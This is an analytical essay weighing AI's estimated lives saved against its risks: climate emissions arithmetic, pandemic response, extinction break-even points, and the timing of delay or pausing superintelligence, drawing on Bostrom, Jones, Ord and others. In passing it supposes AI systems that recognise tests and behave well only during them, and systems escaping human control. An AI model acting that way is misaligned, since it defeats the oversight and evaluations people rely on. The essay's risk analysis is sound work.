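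Other critics think the estimate is too low because it leaves out hunger, floods, war and infectious disease. It also leaves out the lives that cleaner air saves when people burn less fuel. *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (Parncutt, 2019) included deaths from hunger, disease and violence, and proposed one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon, which is about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, and the range is roughly 1,200 to 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per death.

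The table applies each conversion to a net saving of 1,050 million tonnes (Mt). This is the IEA's estimate of what existing AI applications could save in 2035, minus data centres' emissions.

| Estimate | Deaths included | Tonnes of CO2 per death | Deaths prevented by cutting 1,050 Mt (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressler, 2021, 4.1°C of warming | Heat and cold, to 2100 | 4,434 | 237,000 |
| Bressler, 2021, 2.4°C of warming | Heat and cold, to 2100 | 9,318 | 113,000 |
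| Bressler, 2025, people stay as vulnerable to heat | Heat and cold, to 2300 | 2,542 | 413,000 |
| Bressler, 2025, rising incomes protect people | Heat and cold, to 2300 | 7,309 | 144,000 |
| Parncutt | Many causes, over one to two centuries | About 3,700 | 286,000 |

The rows agree less well than they appear to, because they cover different periods. About half the deaths behind the 7,309-tonne figure occur more than a century after the emissions. If only deaths in the first hundred years are counted, it takes about 14,600 tonnes to cause one death (arithmetic).

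### The combined table

The next table uses the 2021 estimate of 4,434 tonnes. It generously assumes that businesses achieve all of the IEA's potential cuts. It also assumes that AI prevents 10% of the 2.5 million deaths expected each year from natural pandemics, which would require vaccines about 58 days sooner. AI might save close to that much time if it made a quarter of the work ten times faster. The number of added attacks is the median from Righetti's main scenario.

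| Effect of AI | Amount | Deaths prevented for each year of the effect (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts from existing applications | 1,400 Mt | 316,000 |
| Faster response to natural pandemics | 10% of 2.5 million deaths | 250,000 |
| Data centres | 350 Mt | −79,000 |
| Added attacks by lone attackers | 12,000 deaths | −12,000 |
| Total | | 475,000 |

The climate deaths in each row result from one year's emissions but are spread over the decades to 2100, while the pandemic deaths occur during the pandemic.

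Twenty years of these effects would prevent about 9.5 million deaths. The break-even point for extinction risk, counting only people alive now, is:

break-even risk = deaths prevented a year × number of years ÷ people alive

With 8 billion people alive, this comes to 0.12%, or about 1 in 840. If building the AI carried a one-time extinction risk higher than that, the expected deaths would exceed the expected lives saved.

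The superforecasters put the risk that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, which amounts to 30 million expected deaths, more than three times the number AI would prevent in 20 years. The AI experts put the risk at 3%, or 240 million expected deaths. But these forecasts cover most of a century, and the benefits might also last longer than 20 years. If AI prevented 475,000 deaths a year, it would take 64 years to offset the superforecasters' risk and about 500 years to offset the experts'.

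### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumption changed | Deaths prevented a year | Break-even extinction risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 475,000 | 0.12% |
| Bressler's high estimate of deaths per tonne | 950,000 | 0.24% |
| 2.4°C of warming | 351,000 | 0.09% |
| Bressler's low estimate, in which warming saves lives | 58,000 | 0.01% |
| Businesses achieve 30% of the cuts and rebound cancels 30% of that | 225,000 | 0.06% |
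| AI prevents 1% of natural pandemic deaths | 250,000 | 0.06% |
| Attacks add 303,000 deaths, Righetti's upper end | 184,000 | 0.05% |
| AI-driven growth adds 910 Mt of emissions | 270,000 | 0.07% |
| AI-driven growth adds 8,900 Mt of emissions | −1.5 million | None |

All these figures come from arithmetic. Only the last change makes the total negative by itself, but a combination of several moderate changes can too. Suppose businesses achieve 30% of the cuts with the same rebound, AI prevents 1% of pandemic deaths, attacks add 50,000 deaths a year, and growth adds 315 Mt of emissions, the low end of the range calculated from the IEA's figures. AI would then cause about 109,000 more deaths a year than it prevented, not counting extinction.

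### Why growth needs its own account

The 8,900 Mt comes from the En-ROADS run in which AI makes the world economy 25% larger and adds 0.3°C of warming by 2100. At one death per 4,434 tonnes, each year of those emissions would kill about 2 million people. By calculation, growth would cancel the gains in the main table once it added about 2,100 Mt of emissions a year.

The conversion behind the 2 million leaves out the protection that extra income buys, such as air conditioning, homes in cooler parts of a city and less work in the hottest hours, so that figure is not the net effect of growth. Bressler's 2025 figures imply that rising incomes prevent about 65% of the deaths that each tonne would otherwise cause.

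The Climate Impact Lab found a similar pattern in *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*. If emissions are very high and people's vulnerability doesn't change, climate change causes 221 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100. Income growth reduces this to 104, and adapting to a hotter climate reduces it further to 73. The lab counts the cost of adapting as equivalent to another 11 deaths. These reductions come from all the economic growth expected this century, so the part due to AI would be much smaller.

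Growth also reduces deaths unrelated to heat. Clancy cites evidence that as countries get richer, they devote more of their spending and research to health. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a 25% richer world had a 3.3% lower death rate, growth would prevent about 2 million of those deaths a year, roughly as many as its emissions caused (arithmetic).

Whether growth from AI helps protect people from heat depends on who gets richer. Bressler expects 83% of the deaths from extra emissions to occur in low and lower-middle-income countries, and 75% in southern Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the growth the IEA expects from AI would be in China, India and rich countries. India would have more money to protect its people from heat, but Niger might not. Niger has 0.3% of the world's population and would suffer about 4% of the deaths, according to ProPublica.

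A fair total should therefore show growth separately, with both its emissions and its health benefits. Leaving growth out, as the main table does, amounts to assuming that these effects cancel out.

### Counting people who have not been born

Putting more value on the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk, as in Clancy's model of faster science. It changes the other rows of the table much less, because the population can recover from smaller disasters.

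If future people together count for ten times as much as the present population, the break-even point falls from 0.12% to about 0.011%, or 1 in 9,300. If they count for a hundred times as much, it falls to 1 in 85,000. One low estimate is that 10 million billion people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Giving each of them the same weight as a living person lowers the calculated break-even point to about one in a billion. The rest of the table then hardly matters, because anyone who thinks AI has even a tiny chance of causing extinction would have to reject AI unless it also lowered extinction risk from other causes.

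The main table already includes some future people, since some of those who would die from heat in the 2090s have not been born. Restricting it to people alive now would slightly reduce the climate gain.

### When failures happen together

A risk portfolio is the set of dangers that people try to reduce together. Like an investment portfolio, it is safer when its parts don't all go wrong at once. AI could make several go wrong together, because the same models might help attackers, run power grids and design vaccines.

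Suppose an engineered pandemic and a collapse of AI-run infrastructure each have a 5% chance of happening over some period, and each would kill 100 million people. The chance of both is:

chance of both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the 5% and r is the correlation, which is 0 if the two events are independent and 1 if they always happen together.

| | Independent (r = 0) | Partly linked (r = 0.5) |
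|---|---|---|
| Chance that neither happens | 90.25% | 92.6% |
| Chance that exactly one happens | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| Chance that both happen | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| Expected deaths if the deaths simply add up | 10 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths if both together kill 400 million | 10.5 million | 15.3 million |

The scenario and figures are invented. If the deaths add up, linking the two events leaves expected deaths unchanged but makes it about ten times as likely that both happen. If each disaster also makes the other worse, for example because hospitals lose power during the pandemic, expected deaths rise by almost half.

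The effect can be larger when AI provides the defence. Suppose the chance of an engineered outbreak is 2%, and an AI system meant to detect and contain it fails 10% of the time. If the outbreak and the system's failure are independent, the chance of an uncontained outbreak is 0.2%. But an attacker who can bypass one model's safeguards may also know how to evade a defence built on that model. If the defence fails in 60% of real attacks, the chance rises to 1.2%. Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem, because the system could still fail only 10% of the time overall.

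Even a precaution could cause a linked failure. If governments had to shut down the most capable models after a dangerous incident, vaccine developers who relied on those models would lose them. Keeping older tools and trained staff available would limit the damage.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises existential risk researchers for assessing one hazard at a time and paying too little attention to how failures spread. Its example is cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. This might seem safe by itself, but if a war or volcanic eruption stopped the programme for long enough, the warming it had masked would return quickly, adding to the first disaster.

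### Three decision rules

People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to build the AI. Someone who follows expected value would build it if it prevents more expected deaths than it causes. Someone who caps catastrophic risk would reject it if the probability of disaster exceeds a fixed limit, however many lives it would save. Someone who follows a worst-case rule would choose whichever option, building it or not, has the less bad worst outcome.

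The strict worst-case rule gives no answer here. An engineered pathogen could end humanity without any new AI, so the worst outcome is extinction either way. The rule becomes usable only if people agree on how unlikely an outcome must be before they ignore it.

The next table applies all three rules to the 9.5 million deaths prevented over 20 years. It uses an invented cap of 0.05% and an invented cutoff of 1% for the worst-case rule, which excludes anything less likely than that.

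| Extinction risk from AI | Net deaths prevented over 20 years (arithmetic) | Expected value | 0.05% cap | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8.7 million | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | −20.9 million | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 3% (AI experts) | −230.5 million | Reject | Reject | Reject |

At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the AI passes only the worst-case rule, although that rule sounds like the most cautious of the three. The AI would fail it if the cut-off were lowered to 0.1%.

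The cap is easier to apply and stops small benefits to many people from justifying a large chance of disaster. But it would allow an AI that saved nobody and carried a 0.04% risk of extinction. Ten such projects would together carry a risk of about 0.4%. Regulators would need to cap the combined risk and assess whether each project was worth having.

In principle, a cap on total extinction risk could allow more AI risk if AI made other causes of extinction less likely. But in the tournament forecasts, AI adds more extinction risk than it would remove even by eliminating all the risk from pathogens. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction at about 0.012% from pathogens and 0.38% from AI. Biorisk experts put the risk from pathogens at about 1%, and AI experts put the risk from AI at 3%.

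### The case against expected value

Cremer and Kemp object to using expected value for these decisions at all. The method works well when people know the probabilities, but for existential risks the probabilities are usually low and highly uncertain. Multiplying them by a number of lives can make a guess look like a scientific result. It can also hide ethical choices, such as how much weight to give people who may never exist.

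They also warn of fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. In a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal almost certainly shouldn't believe him, but the promised reward is so large that paying has the higher expected value. The one-in-a-billion break-even point creates the same problem. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers set a plausibility threshold and put little effort into risks below it. They want a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking.

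Part of the answer to fanaticism is that the argument can leave future generations out. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. His simplest version is:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × extinction risk × value of life

He assumes that 1% more spending reduces the risk by at least 0.01%, that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. In his fuller model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of national income each year for a decade, or 8.3% if the extinction risk is 0.5%. In some scenarios the optimum is zero, mostly where the risk is low and safety work has little effect.

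Jones values only people alive now in these calculations, so his result doesn't depend on trillions of future lives. He can add future generations as a separate term to show how much difference they make. He answers the objection about fanaticism but not the one about unreliable probabilities, because his 1% is still an assumption based on expert opinion.

Break-even points help a little with the second objection. Someone using the main table doesn't need to know the exact extinction risk, only whether it is above or below 0.12%. A plausibility threshold requires a similar judgement, because people can't dismiss a risk as too unlikely without some idea of its probability. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about hidden values is harder to answer. Analysts can address it only by stating whose deaths they count and showing the results with and without future people.

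### Reporting the total

The 475,000 figure would be misleading without its range, since uncertainty about temperature deaths alone could put it anywhere from 58,000 to 950,000. Adding up the worst value in every row would also be misleading, because the rows are linked. Faster AI progress would probably bring quicker vaccines and more growth, but also more capable attackers and a higher risk of losing control of AI. Separate totals for slow and rapid progress, each based on consistent assumptions, would be better.

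Break-even points should appear beside the total so readers can compare them with their own beliefs. In the main table, they are 2,100 Mt a year of extra emissions from growth (if growth brings no health benefits) and a 0.12% extinction risk over 20 years. The extinction figure applies only to decisions that affect whether people build the AI at all.

Analysts can find the assumption that matters most by varying each one across its plausible range and comparing how much the total changes. Over 20 years, replacing Bressler's low estimate with his high one changes the total by 18 million deaths. Including the emissions from 25% growth changes it by 40 million. Using the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk instead of the superforecasters' changes it by 210 million (arithmetic). A report on AI's net effect should therefore state its estimate of extinction risk first, along with who made it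 and which years it covers.

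## Whether delay or speed lowers total risk

The risk that AI causes human extinction depends partly on when developers build the most capable systems, because safety research may make later ones less dangerous. But the longer developers wait, the longer people stay exposed to pandemics, climate change and every other danger that a safe and very capable AI might have removed.

### Risks that build up and risks taken once

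In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, builds up with every year of exposure. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Delay adds to state risks, but it can shrink a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

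Bostrom also asked which dangerous technology should arrive first. As McAleese explains the argument, a safe superintelligence could help humanity survive the arrival of advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology. Humanity would therefore face only the risk from AI if superintelligence came first, but the risks from all three technologies if it came last.

Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If AI came first and ended the danger from pandemics, the total risk would be 10%. If AI came last, the two risks would combine to 13%. Developing AI first therefore lowers the total only if rushing raises AI's own risk by less than three percentage points. It may also be too late to choose the order, because biological skills are already spreading.

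### McAleese's calculation

McAleese estimated how a one-year delay would change each risk. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Ord's lower figure, 10%, allows for years of future safety work. McAleese also guessed that researchers would need about 50 years to make AI safe, so each year of work would lower the risk by one percentage point.

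That 1% means one percentage point subtracted each year from the original 50% risk. If each year's work instead removed 1% of the remaining risk, the risk would be about 30% after 50 years (50% × 0.99^50).

| Risk | Chance of existential catastrophe per century (Ord) | Effect of one year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes | 1 in 10,000 | +0.0001 |
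| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | +0.0001 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | +0.001 |
| All of the above | | about +0.003 |
| Superintelligence (McAleese's guess) | | −1 |

On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. Delay would still lower total risk if safety research were a hundred times slower than McAleese guessed.

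McAleese is less sure that delay lowers total risk once he includes engineered pandemics and other new technologies. He treats these as step risks, and Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. If these risks are larger than AI's, or growing, faster AI might lower the total. He thinks one more year of delay might still help, but he doesn't claim the same for centuries. If safety research has diminishing returns, another year of it would eventually remove less risk than the other technologies added.

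For a decision about delay, it makes more sense to count engineered pandemics as a yearly risk than as a step risk. Once many people can make a dangerous virus, the danger returns every year, as it does in Clancy's time of perils.

### How much safer a year has to make AI

Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and climate change add up to about 3.4% over a century, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.035% a year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end both dangers as soon as it arrived. A year's delay then lowers total risk only if it cuts AI's step risk by more than 0.035 percentage points:

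relative cut needed = yearly risk from other causes ÷ AI's step risk

If AI's step risk is 10%, a year of safety work would have to remove 0.35% of it, bringing it down to 9.965%. The lower the risk from AI, the larger the share of it that a year's work must remove.

| AI's step risk | Cut needed to justify one year's delay (arithmetic) | Cut needed to justify two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35% | 0.7% |
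| 3% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 7% |
| 0.38% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 70% |

The lower rows seem to favor speed because they combine a low estimate of AI risk with Ord's much higher estimate of pandemic risk. The superforecasters who gave the 0.38% for AI put the risk of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at only about 0.012%, so on their figures a year's delay needs to cut AI's risk by just 0.04% to break even. With the AI experts' 3% and the biorisk experts' 1%, the cut needed is about 0.4%. This arithmetic leaves out climate change.

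In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an extra year or two in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On Ord's figures, a two-year delay would add 0.07 percentage points of risk from pandemics and climate change. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced AI's risk from 10% to below 9.93%, which two years of serious safety work could plausibly do.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the same two quantities. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, which is consistent with the small reductions in the table. Waiting lowers total risk only while safety keeps improving, so if researchers run out of useful ideas with 3% of the risk left, further delay only adds risk from other dangers.

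### What a planner would risk for growth and health

The calculation so far counts only existential catastrophes. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, also counts the income and health that people would lose by doing without AI. He imagines a planner who wants to maximise everyone's wellbeing and can use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner should keep using it until:

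value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10. For an average American, the left-hand side is about 6, which is the value of a year of life (roughly $250,000) divided by yearly consumption (about $40,000). This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying.

How quickly the ratio rises depends on how much people value extra money. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Consumption would have to grow 55-fold for the ratio to reach 10, the point at which the planner stops. That would take 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. Under stronger risk aversion, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so the planner stops after 2.4 to 4.5 years and accepts a risk of only 2–4%. If the yearly extinction risk is 2%, the stopping point falls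 to a ratio of 5, and the planner never starts, even under logarithmic utility.

Jones chose the 1% and 2% only for illustration. His fuller model does not use them and instead calculates what one-time extinction risk the planner would accept in return for 10% growth with AI, compared with 2% without it.

| Attitude to extra consumption | Risk accepted for faster growth | Risk accepted if AI also halves the death rate |
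|---|---|---|
| Close to logarithmic | 35% | 57% |
| Stronger risk aversion (coefficient of 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Still stronger (coefficient of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate matters so much because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Even infinite consumption would raise the accepted extinction risk to only 7.1% and 2.6% in the two risk-averse cases. But if people lived 200 years instead of 100, a planner who simply added up years of life would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

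Preventing pandemics also saves lives, so this benefit keeps its value in the risk-averse cases, but it is much smaller than the benefit of halving all deaths. Under the last section's assumption, AI would prevent 250,000 pandemic deaths a year. Halving the world's roughly 60 million yearly deaths would save 120 times as many people.

If AI prevents 250,000 deaths a year instead of halving the death rate, Jones's formula raises the accepted risk only from 4.9% to 5.0%, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. If AI prevented those deaths but didn't speed up growth, the planner would accept a risk of just 0.16%, which is below even the superforecasters' 0.38% (both figures in this comparison with Jones's formula, 5.0% and 0.16%, are calculated here for a population of 8 billion). Someone who accepts a large extinction risk for the sake of health must therefore expect AI to do far more than stop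 pandemics, such as cure cancer and slow ageing.

Jones's models also leave out the option of delaying AI until safety work has lowered the risk. He acknowledges that this may be the best option, and that his calculations apply once no further reduction is possible.

### Paying for safety as well as waiting

Jones's 2025 estimates for AI safety spending are large, but his comparison with COVID-19 makes them easier to understand. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

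To allow for uncertainty, he ran his model 10 million times with different assumptions about the size of the risk, how much of it spending could remove and how long people have. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income a year, counting only people alive now. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in a third.

In Jones's model, having more time before the danger arrives lowers both the optimal yearly safety spending and the risk that remains. If the danger is five years away, the optimal spending is 16.9% of income a year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.78%. If it is 20 years away, the optimal spending is 10.2% a year, which cuts the risk to 0.62%. These results depend on Jones's assumption that money can remove half the risk, and on someone actually spending it. Without any safety spending, the risk in his model would still be 1% after 20 years.

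### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In a February 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares say that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever builds it, and they want a global ban. Bostrom answers that everyone alive today will die anyway without superintelligence.

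He considers only people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it at once gives people longer lives on average when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

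Those limits compare building now with never building. Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety work lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best delays when people value future years as much as present ones:

| Yearly fall in AI's risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
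| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if the work is slow, and fast work soon removes most of the risk. The best delay also gets longer if people value the near future more. With a 20% starting risk and safety work that removes 10% of the risk a year, a 3% yearly discount rate raises it from 8 months to 2.6 years.

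The table probably makes short delays look too costly. Spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly means that 2.5% of people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. This makes a real difference to his result. Under his formula, building at once is best if:

starting risk < (death rate without AI − death rate with it) ÷ (death rate without AI + yearly fall in AI's risk)

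If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the highest risk at which building at once makes sense is 19% using his death rate, but about 6% using the actual death rate (arithmetic). Someone who accepts Ord's 10% risk estimate should therefore build at once if the limit is 19% and wait if it is 6%.

Bostrom's more detailed model supports a late pause. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to test, and then to slow down. In one scenario, they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. These rates would cut a 20% risk to about 14% after four months, 10.5% after another year and 8% after the full period. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, ending when the fast progress does. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which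 means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before using it widely.

A year or two is about the right length for such a pause. Bostrom expects a pause to improve safety less if it comes years before the most dangerous systems exist. His rates are assumptions. The gain from testing would also be smaller if systems could recognise tests and behave well only during them.

### His critics

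The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarizes it more mildly as the view that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

Readers of the online version objected mainly to counting only people alive now. One said that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on tiny chances of immortality, which might have wiped out humanity long ago. Another said that people also want their children to have good lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard counting only people alive now as the correct moral view, only as part of a fuller one. He had also planned to study timing from the standpoint of existential risk, but left that out to keep the paper from getting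 longer.

Other readers defended his approach. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people, when asked the question in its simplest form, didn't see human extinction as uniquely bad. This is reasonable evidence that most people care more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, but not that they give future generations no weight, and even a modest weight changes the result.

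About 0.8% of people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them all, and only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 10% AI risk by at least about 8%, to 9.2%. If future people together count for ten times as much as the present population, a cut of about 0.7% is enough (arithmetic). The critics are right that readers need to know how much the result depends on counting future people before they read anything else in the paper.

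### Whether people would use the time

All these calculations assume that delay makes AI safer. In McAleese's calculation, the first year of delay cuts a 50% risk by one percentage point, or 2% of that risk. The same proportion of a 10% risk would be 0.2 points, nearly six times the 0.035 points that a year's delay adds from pandemics and climate change. So even if people wasted four-fifths of the year, delay would still lower total risk slightly.

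But delay could make AI more dangerous. If companies stopped training new models while chips kept getting cheaper and algorithms kept improving, progress could be very sudden once they resumed. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including some too poor to pay for a safety team. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could replace real safety research with paperwork, and that pausing too early could make people less willing to accept a pause later.

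Any of these effects would reverse the result if it raised AI's risk from 10% to 10.01%, unless safety work done in the meantime lowered that risk by more. So for anyone who accepts Ord's figures, pandemic and climate risks hardly matter to the decision, which depends mostly on whether a particular delay would make AI more or less dangerous.

### Whether safe AI would end the other risks

The 0.035% figure holds only if a superintelligence would remove all the risk from engineered pandemics and climate change on the day it arrived. If it removed half, because vaccines and power plants still had to wait for trials and factories, a year's delay would add only half as much risk. For similar reasons, Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates.

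However, the risk from engineered pandemics may not be spread evenly over the century, and this is the most serious reason to hurry. If Ord's whole 1 in 30 fell within a single decade, a year's delay during that decade would add about 0.34 percentage points of pandemic risk, and safety work would have to remove 3.4% of a 10% AI risk to compensate (arithmetic). Delay would still lower total risk if safety work removed 10% of the AI risk a year, but not if it removed 1%.

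The effect of a delay also depends on which systems it covers. If it covers only the most advanced models, attackers can keep using today's models while everyone waits for better defences. If it also restricts models that help with dangerous biology, it lowers pandemic risk directly.

The case for waiting also depends on medical progress. Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments, developed without superintelligence, could make it worth waiting as long as 50 years, because most people alive today would still live to benefit.

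### Who can choose the date

Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, so one company acting alone couldn't provide Amodei's extra year.

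Governments could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom worries that they would exempt military projects, or that a temporary ban would become permanent. An international agreement could cover military projects, but countries might cheat, and strict enforcement could require dangerous surveillance powers. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

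Amodei's essay proposed coordination across the industry and between countries, along with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Companies can admit evaluators without delaying anything, though the evaluators may find good reasons to wait.

Binder also argues that people who care only about their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles with AI than would be best for humanity. Better safety techniques could therefore encourage them to go ahead sooner, while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

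A campaign for delay can also fail and leave things worse. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of winning a two-year pause that cuts AI's risk from 10% to 9.6%. Pandemics and climate change would add 0.07 points, so success would lower total risk by 0.33 points, and a 20% chance of success lowers it by about 0.066 points on average. If failure made companies race more recklessly and raised AI's risk by just 0.09 points, the 80% chance of failure would add 0.072 points, and the campaign would raise total risk on average. The odds are invented, but the same calculation applies to a campaign for speed, which could also fail or provoke a backlash.

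## Getting the benefits without the most dangerous systems

Some AI tools are useful without posing the most serious dangers, though people often treat AI's benefits and dangers as one package, as if anyone who wants faster vaccines must also accept systems that might escape human control. A model that predicts protein shapes can't take over anything, and software that runs a building's heating is no use to a bioterrorist. If tools like these provide most of the benefits, people can have those benefits without building the most dangerous systems.

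### Which uses need which systems

A specialised model does one kind of job, while a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can attempt almost any task on a computer. The table gives a rough judgement of which type of model each use needs.

| Use | AI needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes | Specialised | Works now |
| Designing vaccines and antibodies | Specialised | One small human trial of a fully AI-designed antigen, with modest results |
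| Spotting outbreaks | Specialised | Flagged early COVID-19 cases |
| Checking trial data | Specialised | Pfizer reports saving weeks |
| Drafting trial protocols | Current general model | Faster drafts that still need expert work |
| Saving energy in buildings, vehicles and factories | Specialised | Works in single projects but spreads slowly |
| Finding new battery and solar materials | Specialised | Many candidates, few products |
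| Running whole research programmes | More advanced | Unproven |
| Curing most diseases or slowing ageing | More advanced | Speculative |

The IEA also says AI can help oil and gas companies find methane leaks in satellite data and repair them sooner. It estimates that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 Mt in 2035, which would prevent 316,000 deaths a year without a more advanced model. That is 56% of the 566,000 deaths a year that AI might prevent through emissions cuts and faster vaccines (arithmetic).

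An advanced system should therefore get credit only for what it adds to existing tools. If those tools could prevent half of the 250,000 deaths a year that faster vaccines would prevent, the advanced system would add only the other 125,000. Even if it did no other harm, its break-even extinction risk over 20 years would be about 0.03%, compared with 0.12% for AI as a whole.

If someone expects advanced AI to halve deaths from all causes, the same formula gives a break-even risk of 7.5%. As in Jones's model, the case for the most advanced systems therefore depends mainly on curing other diseases and slowing ageing.

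### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom introduced the idea. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops it into a principle for governments, companies and research funders, and argues that it can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

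Sandberg's chapter in *Differential Technology Development* gives examples of how protective technologies work. Code locks on nuclear weapons make the dangerous technology itself safer. Universal vaccines would leave dangerous pathogens as they are but reduce the harm they do. Solar panels replace coal plants. Solar power also shows how governments can deliberately speed up a protective technology. The price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89%, so governments that supported expensive early panels helped to make later ones cheap.

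Sandberg points out that a protective technology needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing a good project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. But if ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project to be safe, there is also an 89% chance that at least one will make that mistake.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related proposal in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). Under what he calls defensive acceleration, people would build technologies that favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power. He thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt them from safety laws. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First has launched a programme inspired by defensive acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours.

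Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than COVID-19. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, pocket devices detect the virus, and most people wear a mask when the device beeps. The outbreak disappears within two months. As a hypothetical example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number and masks cut it by another 40%, each person infects only 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. Air filters have an advantage over most biological research because they protect against both natural and engineered viruses and give an attacker no help.

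Buterin concedes that defences may arrive too late if AI surpasses people within about five years. In that case, he would add legal liability for harm, possibly extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that seemed too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. One way to do this would be to make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week.

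### Ranking projects by protection and risk

A funder can apply these ideas by giving each project a score:

score = expected deaths prevented ÷ expected deaths added

Both numbers should be measured against the tools people would otherwise have. The funder drops any project that adds more deaths than it prevents, then funds the rest in order of score, starting with the highest, until the money runs out or the total added risk reaches an agreed limit. A company could use the same ranking to decide which models to release.

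| Project (invented figures) | Deaths prevented a year | Deaths added a year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving software for buildings | 40,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Vaccine-design model for vetted laboratories | 60,000 | 1,500 | 40 |
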